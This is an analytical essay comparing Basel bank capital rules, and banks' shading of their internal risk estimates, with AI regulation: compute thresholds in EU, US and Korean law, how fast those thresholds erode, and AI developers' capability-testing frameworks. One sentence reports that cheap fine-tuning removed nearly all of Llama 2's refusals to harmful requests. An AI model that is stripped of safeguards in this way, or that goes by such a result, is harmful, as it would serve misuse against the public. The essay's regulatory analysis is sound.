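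There are innocent explanations for some of this. The study period began with a recession, but the banks underestimated defaults in every year through 2012, including the recovery, while their estimates for the other loans kept pace with actual defaults. Banks moved the portfolios they knew best to internal models first, which should have made those estimates more accurate. They may also have had more market power over these customers and charged them more for that reason. To address this, Behn and colleagues looked only at loans already under internal models. The underestimates were largest for borrowers with low PDs, where understating the PD reduces required capital the most, and banks that were short of capital reported lower PDs, a pattern that market power does not explain.

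Banks do not seem to have gone back and improved the ratings of existing customers, since a customer's estimated probability of default did not change significantly when its loan moved to the new approach. The problem was in new lending, where estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults in 2009 by 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. These models rely mainly on a company's accounts. A loan officer may know that the company's best manager is about to leave, but that fact is hard to put in a model, and the new rules gave banks less reason to try. Banks could also favour companies that looked better on paper than they were.

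If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their own estimated probabilities of default, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. This rough calculation is based on a few unusual years, so it suggests that the gap was large but is not a reliable measure of its size. The effects were also stronger under the advanced version, which lets banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

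### American loans, trading desks and newly approved models

Large American loans allow a similar test because several banks often share one loan, called a syndicated loan, and each tells its supervisors how likely it thinks the borrower is to default. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that, among banks sharing a loan, those with less capital reported lower risk. The link also held within the same bank over time, so it does not merely reflect some banks being permanently more optimistic than others. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque borrowers, for whom an outsider would find a bank's estimate hardest to dispute.

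In the 2014 version of the study, Plosser and Santos put the largest differences in probability of default at one percentage point across a portfolio, enough to raise its capital ratio by as much as a third. A presentation of the work, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, gives a maximum reduction in risk-weighted assets of 20%, which would raise the ratio by a quarter. The typical bias was smaller than these maximums.

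Researchers can check a bank's forecasts of trading losses against its actual daily losses. The Basel rules had each bank estimate the loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. The bank's capital requirement was a multiple of that estimate, so a lower estimate let the bank hold less capital. If losses exceeded the estimate on more than four days in a year, the multiple rose from 3 to as much as 4. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied large banks in North America and Europe. When a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its own estimates significantly more often in the following quarter. The underreporting was more frequent when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed accurate figures.

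The penalty for losses that exceeded the estimate does not seem to have stopped banks from understating their risk. It came only after the bank had already benefited from a lower capital requirement. Even the maximum penalty raised the requirement by only a third, so a bank that understated its risk by half would still have had a lower requirement than if its estimate had been accurate.

In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014) compared risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets at 115 banks in 21 OECD countries before and after supervisors approved the banks' models. The share fell after approval. That alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because the Committee had designed Basel II to reward banks for adopting internal models. The better evidence is that the share fell most at weakly capitalised banks, in countries where supervisors had weak legal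 powers, and where supervisors oversaw many banks using internal models.

German banks responded in much the same way to a different rule, the accounting standard IFRS 9, which required banks to set aside more money for borrowers whose internal rating fell below a certain grade. Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model*, found that banks due to adopt the standard gave better ratings to the same borrowers. This makes it less likely that a quirk of the capital formula explains the other results.

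### Shading or honest disagreement?

Two competent, honest banks can disagree widely about a borrower's risk, especially for the best borrowers, because they hardly ever default. Suppose a bank has lent to 300 excellent companies for a year and none has defaulted. That record is consistent with almost any PD up to about 1%. In the Committee's table, the risk weight rises from 14% at a PD of 0.03%, the lowest the rules allowed, to 92% at a PD of 1%. To choose a PD within that range, the bank has to rely on judgement, or on data about other borrowers that may not resemble its own.

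For a study published in 2013, the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to rate the risk of lending to the same hypothetical set of governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but differed considerably on the level of risk. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the differences would have moved the ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, though most banks were within one point. In a group of about 100 banks, the Committee found that differences in what the banks owned explained up to three-quarters of the variation in their average risk weights. The rest came from differences in the practices of banks and their supervisors.

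*Banking on Disagreement*, a more recent study of American syndicated loans by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, also found that lenders disagree about the same borrower's probability of default. It links the disagreement partly to differences between credit models and partly to the banks' incentives and private information. Borrowers on whom lenders disagreed paid more interest, even after allowing for their other characteristics. The disagreement therefore reflects something lenders care about, and a supervisor who forced all banks to report the same number would lose information.

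Honest errors should be as common at strong banks as at weak ones, and should include both overestimates and underestimates. The Committee's exercise can't test this well, because the answers had no consequences for the banks. The German and American studies can, and both found larger errors at banks that needed capital more. This is good evidence that banks slanted their estimates on average, but much weaker evidence against any particular bank, which can always point to its model and the range of reasonable opinion. That makes it awkward for supervisors to act on, because they have to deal with banks one at a time.

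### Could anyone catch an AI developer doing this?

An AI developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities is in a similar position to a bank rating its own borrowers, because a low result spares it expensive safeguards. But the researchers who found banks understating their risk had evidence that is scarce in AI. They had several banks' ratings of the same borrower, records of whether thousands of loans had defaulted, and some estimates that didn't affect how much capital the bank had to hold. AI developers mostly test only their own models, and catastrophes are too rare to give a yearly rate to check forecasts against.

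A government institute can act as the second lender by repeating a developer's tests on the same AI model. A regulator could also create something like the German comparison by requiring developers to report results for some dangerous abilities before any duty depended on them, then checking whether the results changed after a duty was attached. These results would be harder to interpret than the German data, because AI models improve faster than borrowers' accounts change. A sudden drop in measured danger just after a threshold took effect would still be worth investigating.

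### Which ratio gave the better warning?

If banks understated their own risk, the unweighted leverage ratio might be a better guide to their safety. Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and Vasileios Madouros tested this in their 2012 speech *The Dog and the Frisbee* by comparing about 100 large banks that failed or survived the 2007–09 crisis. The survivors had entered the crisis with significantly higher leverage ratios, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different from those of the banks that failed.

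*Bank Capital* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche, 2013) measured bank performance by share prices instead of failures. During the crisis, banks with more capital had better share returns, particularly among large banks, and this relationship was stronger for the leverage ratio than for the risk-weighted ratio. Before the crisis, neither ratio made much difference to returns.

*Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (Aikman, Galesic, Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2021) examined failure among 116 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio again separated the banks that failed from those that survived better than the risk-weighted ratio did. The paper also found that a short series of yes-or-no questions about a few simple indicators could perform comparably to more complex statistical models. Complex models have more parameters, and there are too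 few banking crises to estimate them well. The sample overlaps heavily with Haldane and Madouros's, so the two results are weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

The leverage ratio most likely succeeded because the largest losses came from assets the rules treated as safe. A bank that held highly rated mortgage securities with a risk weight of 20% needed capital equal to only 1.6% of their value. A bank with a great many of these securities could therefore have a healthy-looking risk-weighted ratio despite a weak leverage ratio.

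However, the pre-crisis evidence probably overstates how well the leverage ratio will predict failures in future. Before the crisis, Basel II let each country decide whether to have a leverage ratio, and most had none. Few banks outside North America were managing their balance sheets to meet one, so the ratio had had little exposure to Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people target it. The ratio is now a binding rule, and in 2018 the Committee warned banks against shrinking their balance sheets around reporting dates to make their ratios look better.

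### Floors and backstops

Basel III kept internal models but limited what a bank can gain from them. Under its permanent output floor, set in 2017, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, with its models and with the standardised approach, and may not report less than 72.5% of the standardised figure. The Basel Committee's timetable raises the floor in steps, from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028. Basel II's transitional rules also set floors, but these were meant to be temporary. They stopped a bank's capital requirement from falling below 95%, then 90%, then 80% of what Basel I would have required.

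The floor applies to the bank's total, so a small portfolio shows best how it works. Suppose a bank has 100 of the corporate loans from the example above and 100 of home mortgages with an LGD of 25%. It honestly estimates the PD at 1% for the companies and 0.5% for the mortgages, but reports half those values. The standardised weights are 100% for the companies and 30% for the mortgages.

| | Standardised approach | Honest model | Shaded model |
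|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans (100) | 100 | 92.3 | 69.6 |
| Mortgages (100) | 30 | 19.5 | 11.8 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 130 | 111.8 | 81.4 |
| Capital at 8%, without the floor | 10.4 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Capital at 8%, with the floor | 10.4 | 8.9 | 7.5 |

The floor is 72.5% of 130, or 94.25. It does not affect the honest bank, whose figure is higher. It raises the shading bank's requirement from 6.5 to 7.5, which recovers a little under half of the capital that shading had saved. The bank can still gain by shading its estimates down to the floor, but shading them further gains it nothing.

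The floor penalises banks whose loans really are that safe. If the lower PDs were the true ones, an honest bank would have to hold 7.5 when its risks warranted only 6.5, and it would again have some reason to prefer riskier borrowers within each class. This is a milder form of the Basel I problem. How serious it is depends on how accurately the standardised weights reflect risk, because the floor is calculated from them.

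The Committee also took some choices away from the banks. Banks may no longer use internal ratings for their shareholdings, according to the Bank for International Settlements. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* also multiplies the correlation by 1.25 for loans to financial firms with at least $100 billion of assets, because such firms tend to get into trouble at the same time.

The leverage ratio uses no estimates by the bank, and it protects against errors in the Committee's own table as well as in banks' models. On the portfolio above, it requires 3% of 200, which is 6, less than the 7.5 required by the output floor. But if a bank holds only the mortgages, its shaded model gives a capital requirement of 0.9 on 100 of loans. The output floor raises this to 1.7, and the leverage ratio raises it to 3. The leverage ratio is generally the stricter rule when the average risk weight is below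 37.5%, since 8% of 37.5 is 3. (The true crossing point is somewhat higher, because the leverage ratio counts only the better kinds of capital.)

On its own, the leverage ratio would encourage banks to prefer risky borrowers, as Basel I did. The risk-weighted rule prevents this by requiring more capital for loans to those borrowers. Hernández de Cos defends Basel III on these grounds, arguing that no single measure is perfect but several together are harder to game, because each makes up for the faults and bad incentives of the others. Liquidity rules limit how far a bank can rely on funding that may be withdrawn suddenly, a danger that both capital ratios miss.

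The argument is sound as long as the measures fail in different ways. The leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio do, because one depends on the size of the balance sheet and the other on its composition. The output floor is less independent, since banks under it still rely on the same asset classes and often on the same outside credit ratings. All of them use the accounting value of the bank's capital, so they all look too good if the bank has not yet recorded a loss.

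### The price of 1,850 pages

Adding a new measure to correct each old one has made the framework very long. In his March 2026 speech, Hernández de Cos observed that it runs to about 1,850 pages, more than a complete edition of Shakespeare. By a standard readability formula, Basel III takes about 19 years of schooling to follow, compared with 16 for Basel II. The new standardised approach for trading losses needs about twice as many inputs as the old one. In Europe, reporting to supervisors accounts for an estimated 1.5% of banks' operating expenses.

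Complexity has other drawbacks that are harder to measure. It makes a bank more difficult to judge, both for investors and for its own directors. The rules also helped the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Large banks can spread the expense of specialists over more business than small ones can, and Behn and colleagues found that in Germany, the big banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that did not.

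The 2026 debate is about which rules to remove. Hernández de Cos's slides show a large international bank facing six separate minimum requirements, most with several buffers on top, and he asks whether fewer could achieve the same result. He also asks whether simple banks could have simpler rules and whether supervisors' judgement could replace some detailed rules, though he does not recommend any of these changes. Relying on judgement would be difficult because supervisors would need the authority and the courage to act on it, and those in different countries would judge differently.

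Researchers have not settled how simple the rules should be. In a 2015 draft, Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would serve financial stability better. In a later version they were more cautious, saying that sophisticated rules may backfire when regulators can't easily detect misbehaviour, and that it was beyond the paper's scope to weigh this against the benefits of better-directed lending. Their caution seems right, because the German data show the harm done when banks understated their risk, but not how much worse banks would have lent under flat risk weights.

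Still, some parts of the framework are more expensive than others. A leverage ratio needs rules for counting exposures, but it does not need a supervisor to examine a hundred models with thousands of parameters, as some German banks' supervisors had to. Removing the backstops would save little and leave the models without a check. Restricting the models further would save more, and the evidence on shading suggests it would reduce accuracy by less than the models' designers would have expected. Regulators are still arguing about where banks should be allowed to use internal models. *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* (Devasabai, 2026) reported that in April 2026 British regulators were reviewing American and European proposals before finishing their own rules on internal models for trading losses. The Committee had first allowed such models thirty years earlier.

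## Can training compute do the work of a risk weight?

The leverage ratio was a better warning sign before the 2007–09 crisis partly because it did not depend on a bank's opinion of its own loans. People who write AI laws are drawn to training compute for a similar reason. A developer can argue for months about whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, but the number of operations used to train the model can be worked out from the chips used and how long they ran.

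### The thresholds in law

Legislators set compute thresholds in powers of ten. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

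New York's legislature first defined a covered model by both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version adopts California's definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, will write the detailed rules and enforce them.

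South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, used the same figure.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³, as a guideline | In force | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
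| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Publish a short report on each model and report critical incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's |
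| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | In force | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and prepare for incidents |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the federal government |

A developer whose model crosses any of these compute thresholds must examine the model and report on it. None of the laws specifies how strong safeguards must be for a given amount of compute, whereas Basel I required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their corporate loans.

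### How a developer counts

The EU has the most detailed counting rules, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They do not bind developers, but the Commission enforces the Act on the basis of them. A developer may count in either of two ways. For many language models, it can use the approximation

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

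where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training run. Or it can count from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Here N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is each chip's top speed and U is the share of that speed they achieve on average.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer used 12,000 chips for 90 days, each running at 40% of its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the second formula gives 3.7 × 10²⁵. A regulator who doubted the developer's account of the model could therefore check it against the bill for the chips.

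The Commission expects developers to make this estimate before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The estimate may be wrong by up to 30%, which matters only near the threshold. For example, a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ might actually use 1.04 × 10²⁵.

The count includes training after the main run, such as the developer's later fine-tuning. It also includes the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The count excludes compute spent on safety tests and failed experiments.

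A developer also does not have to count the computation used to train a "parent" model when it distills a smaller one, that is, trains the smaller model on the parent's outputs. This is a considerable gap, because the smaller model gets some of its ability from computation that is counted only in the parent's total. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's first version closed the gap by covering models distilled from frontier models at a computing cost of more than $5 million. California's definition, which New York then adopted, does not mention distillation.

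A developer whose model exceeds the EU's training-compute threshold may try to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept good safeguards as grounds for reclassifying a model. Similarly, a bank can't exempt a loan from the capital rules by promising to monitor the borrower closely.

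### When somebody else modifies the model

Many companies adapt existing models instead of training their own. In the EU, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example above, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the original model is in the systemic-risk category and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

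California's law adds the compute used for later modifications to the compute used for the original training run, but its duties apply to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, the law does not cover a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model.

Both approaches spare thousands of small businesses but miss cheap changes that make a model more dangerous. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 on fine-tuning Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, and removed nearly all of its refusals to answer harmful requests. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". A rule about safeguards would have to be based on what a modification did, because its size is a poor guide to its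 effects.

### Why legislators like it

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph argues that compute is easier to regulate than capability because data centres already meter, log and bill it. The amounts are also hard to hide. At the chip speed in the example, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A developer reporting half the true figure would have to keep 35 million chip-hours out of its cloud provider's records and its own accounts. A bank that reports a default probability of 0.5% instead of 1% has no such records to hide, because the true probability isn't written down anywhere.

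The expense also exempts most small developers without anyone having to define "small". A university laboratory rarely has $14 million for the chips needed to reach 10²⁵, let alone ten times that. Developers also plan large runs in advance, so a regulator can learn about a model before it exists, which is impossible with tests of the model's abilities.

Training compute is verifiable in principle, but in practice the regulator mostly relies on what the developer reports. Officials can check those reports only if they have the legal power to demand the invoices and logs.

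### The same count, different abilities

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do, partly because of differences in their data. A developer that replaces repetitive web pages with carefully chosen textbooks and worked solutions can get a more capable model from the same number of operations.

Training after the main run is a bigger problem for the measure. In the main run, called pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict text. The developer then improves the model in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the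 difference came from reinforcement learning.

EU and California laws both count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but they count each one the same as an operation in pretraining. If reinforcement learning added a tenth to a model's total compute, the total counted under these laws would rise by a tenth, however much the model's abilities improved. Basel I had a similar fault because it gave every corporate loan the same risk weight.

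Training compute doesn't include the computation a model uses when answering. A reasoning model can work on a problem for minutes or hours before it answers, and it does better with more time. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress on three capability measures sped up around the time developers began to use more computation for answering, more reinforcement learning and models that reason in writing. These changes came within months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A fourth measure, based on coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

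The threshold also does not reflect how people use the model. A model that answers questions from the public, with filters on dangerous topics, has the same training compute as an identical copy that runs unsupervised with access to a company's servers.

### Closer to a leverage ratio than to Basel I

Basel I at least weighted different classes of asset differently, whereas the compute thresholds in force have no such classes. The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, even those performed at lower numerical precision. Compute is therefore more like total exposure, the unweighted figure in the leverage ratio. Both measure size, and a firm can't lower either one by making optimistic estimates of risk.

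The 2023 US executive order came closest to using a risk weight. It set the compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than for other models, in effect treating each operation on that data as a thousand times riskier. Like the weights in Basel I, the factor was a round number based more on judgement than on measurement. But it directed officials' attention to small models in a dangerous field, which a single threshold for all models cannot do.

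Compute is a weaker measure than total exposure in that it gives no upper bound on the harm a model might do. A bank with 100 of loans can lose at most 100 on them. The leverage ratio also requires twice as much capital when exposure doubles, whereas the same legal duties apply to a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations as to one trained with 2 × 10²⁷.

In its legal form, a compute threshold most resembles the asset-size thresholds in national banking law. American regulators, for instance, apply progressively stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion of assets. These thresholds help supervisors decide where to spend their time, and don't imply that a bank becomes dangerous on the day it reaches $100 billion. Compute works reasonably well for that purpose, but supervisors can't use it to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be.

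### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

Size lines go out of date, and in AI they do so unusually quickly, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor of r each year, the time until it drops from C₀ to a threshold T is

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0 / T)}{\ln r}$$

Suppose an ability that worries regulators first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and r is 3. Developers could produce the same ability with 10²⁵ operations after ln 10 / ln 3 years, or about 2.1 years. After that, new models with this ability can fall outside the EU's presumption. An ability that first needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would fall below California's threshold in less than eight months.

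*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. More recent figures are mostly hearsay. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies.

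| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Assumed in the example | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |
| Rumours that Davidson mentions | 10-fold | 1 year |

According to Davidson, a company would probably calculate such a gain by working out how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model, then dividing by the compute that model actually used. To take invented figures, if last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ and the new model took 3 × 10²⁵, the gain is about threefold. But many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a gain measured at the frontier may exaggerate how fast an ability becomes available to developers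 with a tenth of the compute. The bottom row of the table is therefore probably too fast for those developers, even if the rumours are true.

In the other direction, Ho and colleagues measured only how well models predict text. They left out reinforcement learning and extra computation when a model is used, which have since become major sources of ability. Two years is a sensible planning figure for a regulator, and about as long as a legislature takes to amend a law.

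### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on pretraining loss that could eventually improve these estimates. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

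That does not mean thresholds now erode seven times as fast. Loss can fall because a developer uses more compute or because it uses compute more efficiently, and only the efficiency gains erode a compute threshold. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to know how much compute went into each model.

The steep line may partly reflect OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, in larger and larger runs. If so, a compute threshold would have registered the larger runs. The sample is also small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

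The earlier, flatter line is stronger evidence against simple measures of any kind. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A regulator who tracked only pretraining would have missed almost all of that improvement.

### How many models are over the line?

While existing abilities come to take less compute, developers also train larger models, so a growing number of models cross each threshold. When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above 10²³ operations and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Epoch had identified just over 30 above 10²⁵ by about that time. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi,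 2026) reported that tens more were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. If the forecast is right, the American threshold of 10²⁶ will by then cover more models than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ did in mid-2025. A category meant for a few exceptional models would become ordinary, and officials would have less time for each model.

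### Raise it, index it or replace it

Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ figure, Bertuzzi reports, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. It can change the figure without a new law. An internal note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the published text still had 10²⁵ in September. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

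Banking has the same problem in a milder form. In 2010 Congress applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion of assets. Inflation and growth pushed more banks over the threshold each year, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply some of the rules to banks with at least $100 billion. If the threshold had grown in line with the American economy, it would have been about $70 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, was subject to the lighter rules when it failed in March 2023.

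The Federal Reserve plans another change to the thresholds that trigger tougher capital rules. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in June that banks hoped regulators would index the thresholds to economic growth. A published formula leaves less room for lobbying than occasional revision by a vote in Congress. Indexing works for dollar thresholds because government statisticians already measure the economy and everyone agrees which way the thresholds should move.

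Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. At the lower rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations set in October 2023 would have to rise to 6.4 × 10²⁷ after three years to keep covering only the largest models. To keep covering models with the same abilities, it would have to fall threefold a year, reaching 3.7 × 10²⁴ over the same period. The two resulting thresholds differ by a factor of more than 1,700.

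EU law leans towards the first aim. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission does not treat them as a fixed level. Raising the compute threshold would be consistent with that. California's law instead defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That definition would call for lowering the threshold. The state's legislators saw this difficulty and wrote into the law that models behind the frontier might one day need separate legislation.

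A relative threshold would at least keep the number of models manageable. Kumar and Manning calculate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would catch 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The Commission already receives developers' compute estimates, so it could calculate the threshold. But a new model could escape scrutiny because a rival had trained a larger one, even though the new model was no safer. That flaw is acceptable in a rule for deciding which developers officials visit first, but much less so in one that determines who must guard against misuse.

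In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. One clear advantage over compute is that perplexity improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in reply but warned against basing a limit on them. Perplexity does not cover reinforcement learning, so a limit would encourage developers to do more of it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much capability rises at the same perplexity, using models with published weights. Among models with equal perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers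 far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Perplexity would also lack much of what makes compute useful to a regulator. Results depend on the text used for the test and on how each company divides text into tokens. OpenAI tested on its own private code, which no outsider can check. A common test would need text that developers had never seen, and they would have a strong incentive to train on similar text. Compute is a cruder measure, but a regulator can check it against the bills of a cloud provider, which has no stake in the result.

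Christoph would keep compute as the measure but weight it by risk. Developers would buy tradable permits for large training runs, and those with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute. Christoph compares this to bank capital and accepts that compute is not the same as harm. The weights would come from independent evaluations, so the scheme could be no more accurate than those evaluations.

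The EU already has a simpler remedy for models that are small but dangerous. The Commission may place a model in the systemic-risk category even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, much as a bank supervisor may require more capital than the formula gives. This power matters more as developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Yet the February note that added the compute threshold to the Commission's list for 2026 also moved work on the systemic-risk criteria further down that list.

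## Can capability tests do the work of a risk weight?

The European Commission has to judge what a small but dangerous model can do in order to place it in the systemic-risk category. AI developers already make such judgements under their safety frameworks. Like a risk weight, a capability threshold ties a requirement to an estimate of danger, but the company that makes the estimate would also have to pay for the safeguards.

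### From a test to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three main kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (doing the research that produces better AI). *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could open new ones. OpenAI may release a High model only once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

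OpenAI first applied the upper threshold in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the Astra model had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews whether the safeguards for such a model are good enough. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*).

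Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set fixed capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic has moved away from the fixed levels. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it keeps a roadmap of safety goals and publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports describe what its models can do, how somebody might use them to cause a catastrophe, and what Anthropic is doing about that risk.

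Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic selects the reviewers, and the Trust must approve them.

In Basel terms, Anthropic has moved from the first pillar, a minimum requirement, towards the third, disclosure. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. This is reasonable advice for one company, but it implies that a voluntary minimum may not survive once it becomes expensive.

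Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels. The company's testers run "early warning" evaluations with an alert threshold set below the dangerous level, so that it has time to prepare. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan. Before release, staff must make a written case that the safeguards are adequate, and an internal governance body decides whether to accept it.

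| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | In-house tests, with some outside experts | In-house tests, summarised in Risk Reports | Early warning evaluations |
| Trigger | High or Critical capability | An overall judgement of risk | An alert threshold below each critical level |
| Safeguard | Before release if High; during development too if Critical | Set out in the roadmap and Risk Reports | Security for the weights, and a written safety case before release |
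| Who decides | Leadership, advised by an internal group | Leadership; a trust can request outside review | Internal governance bodies |

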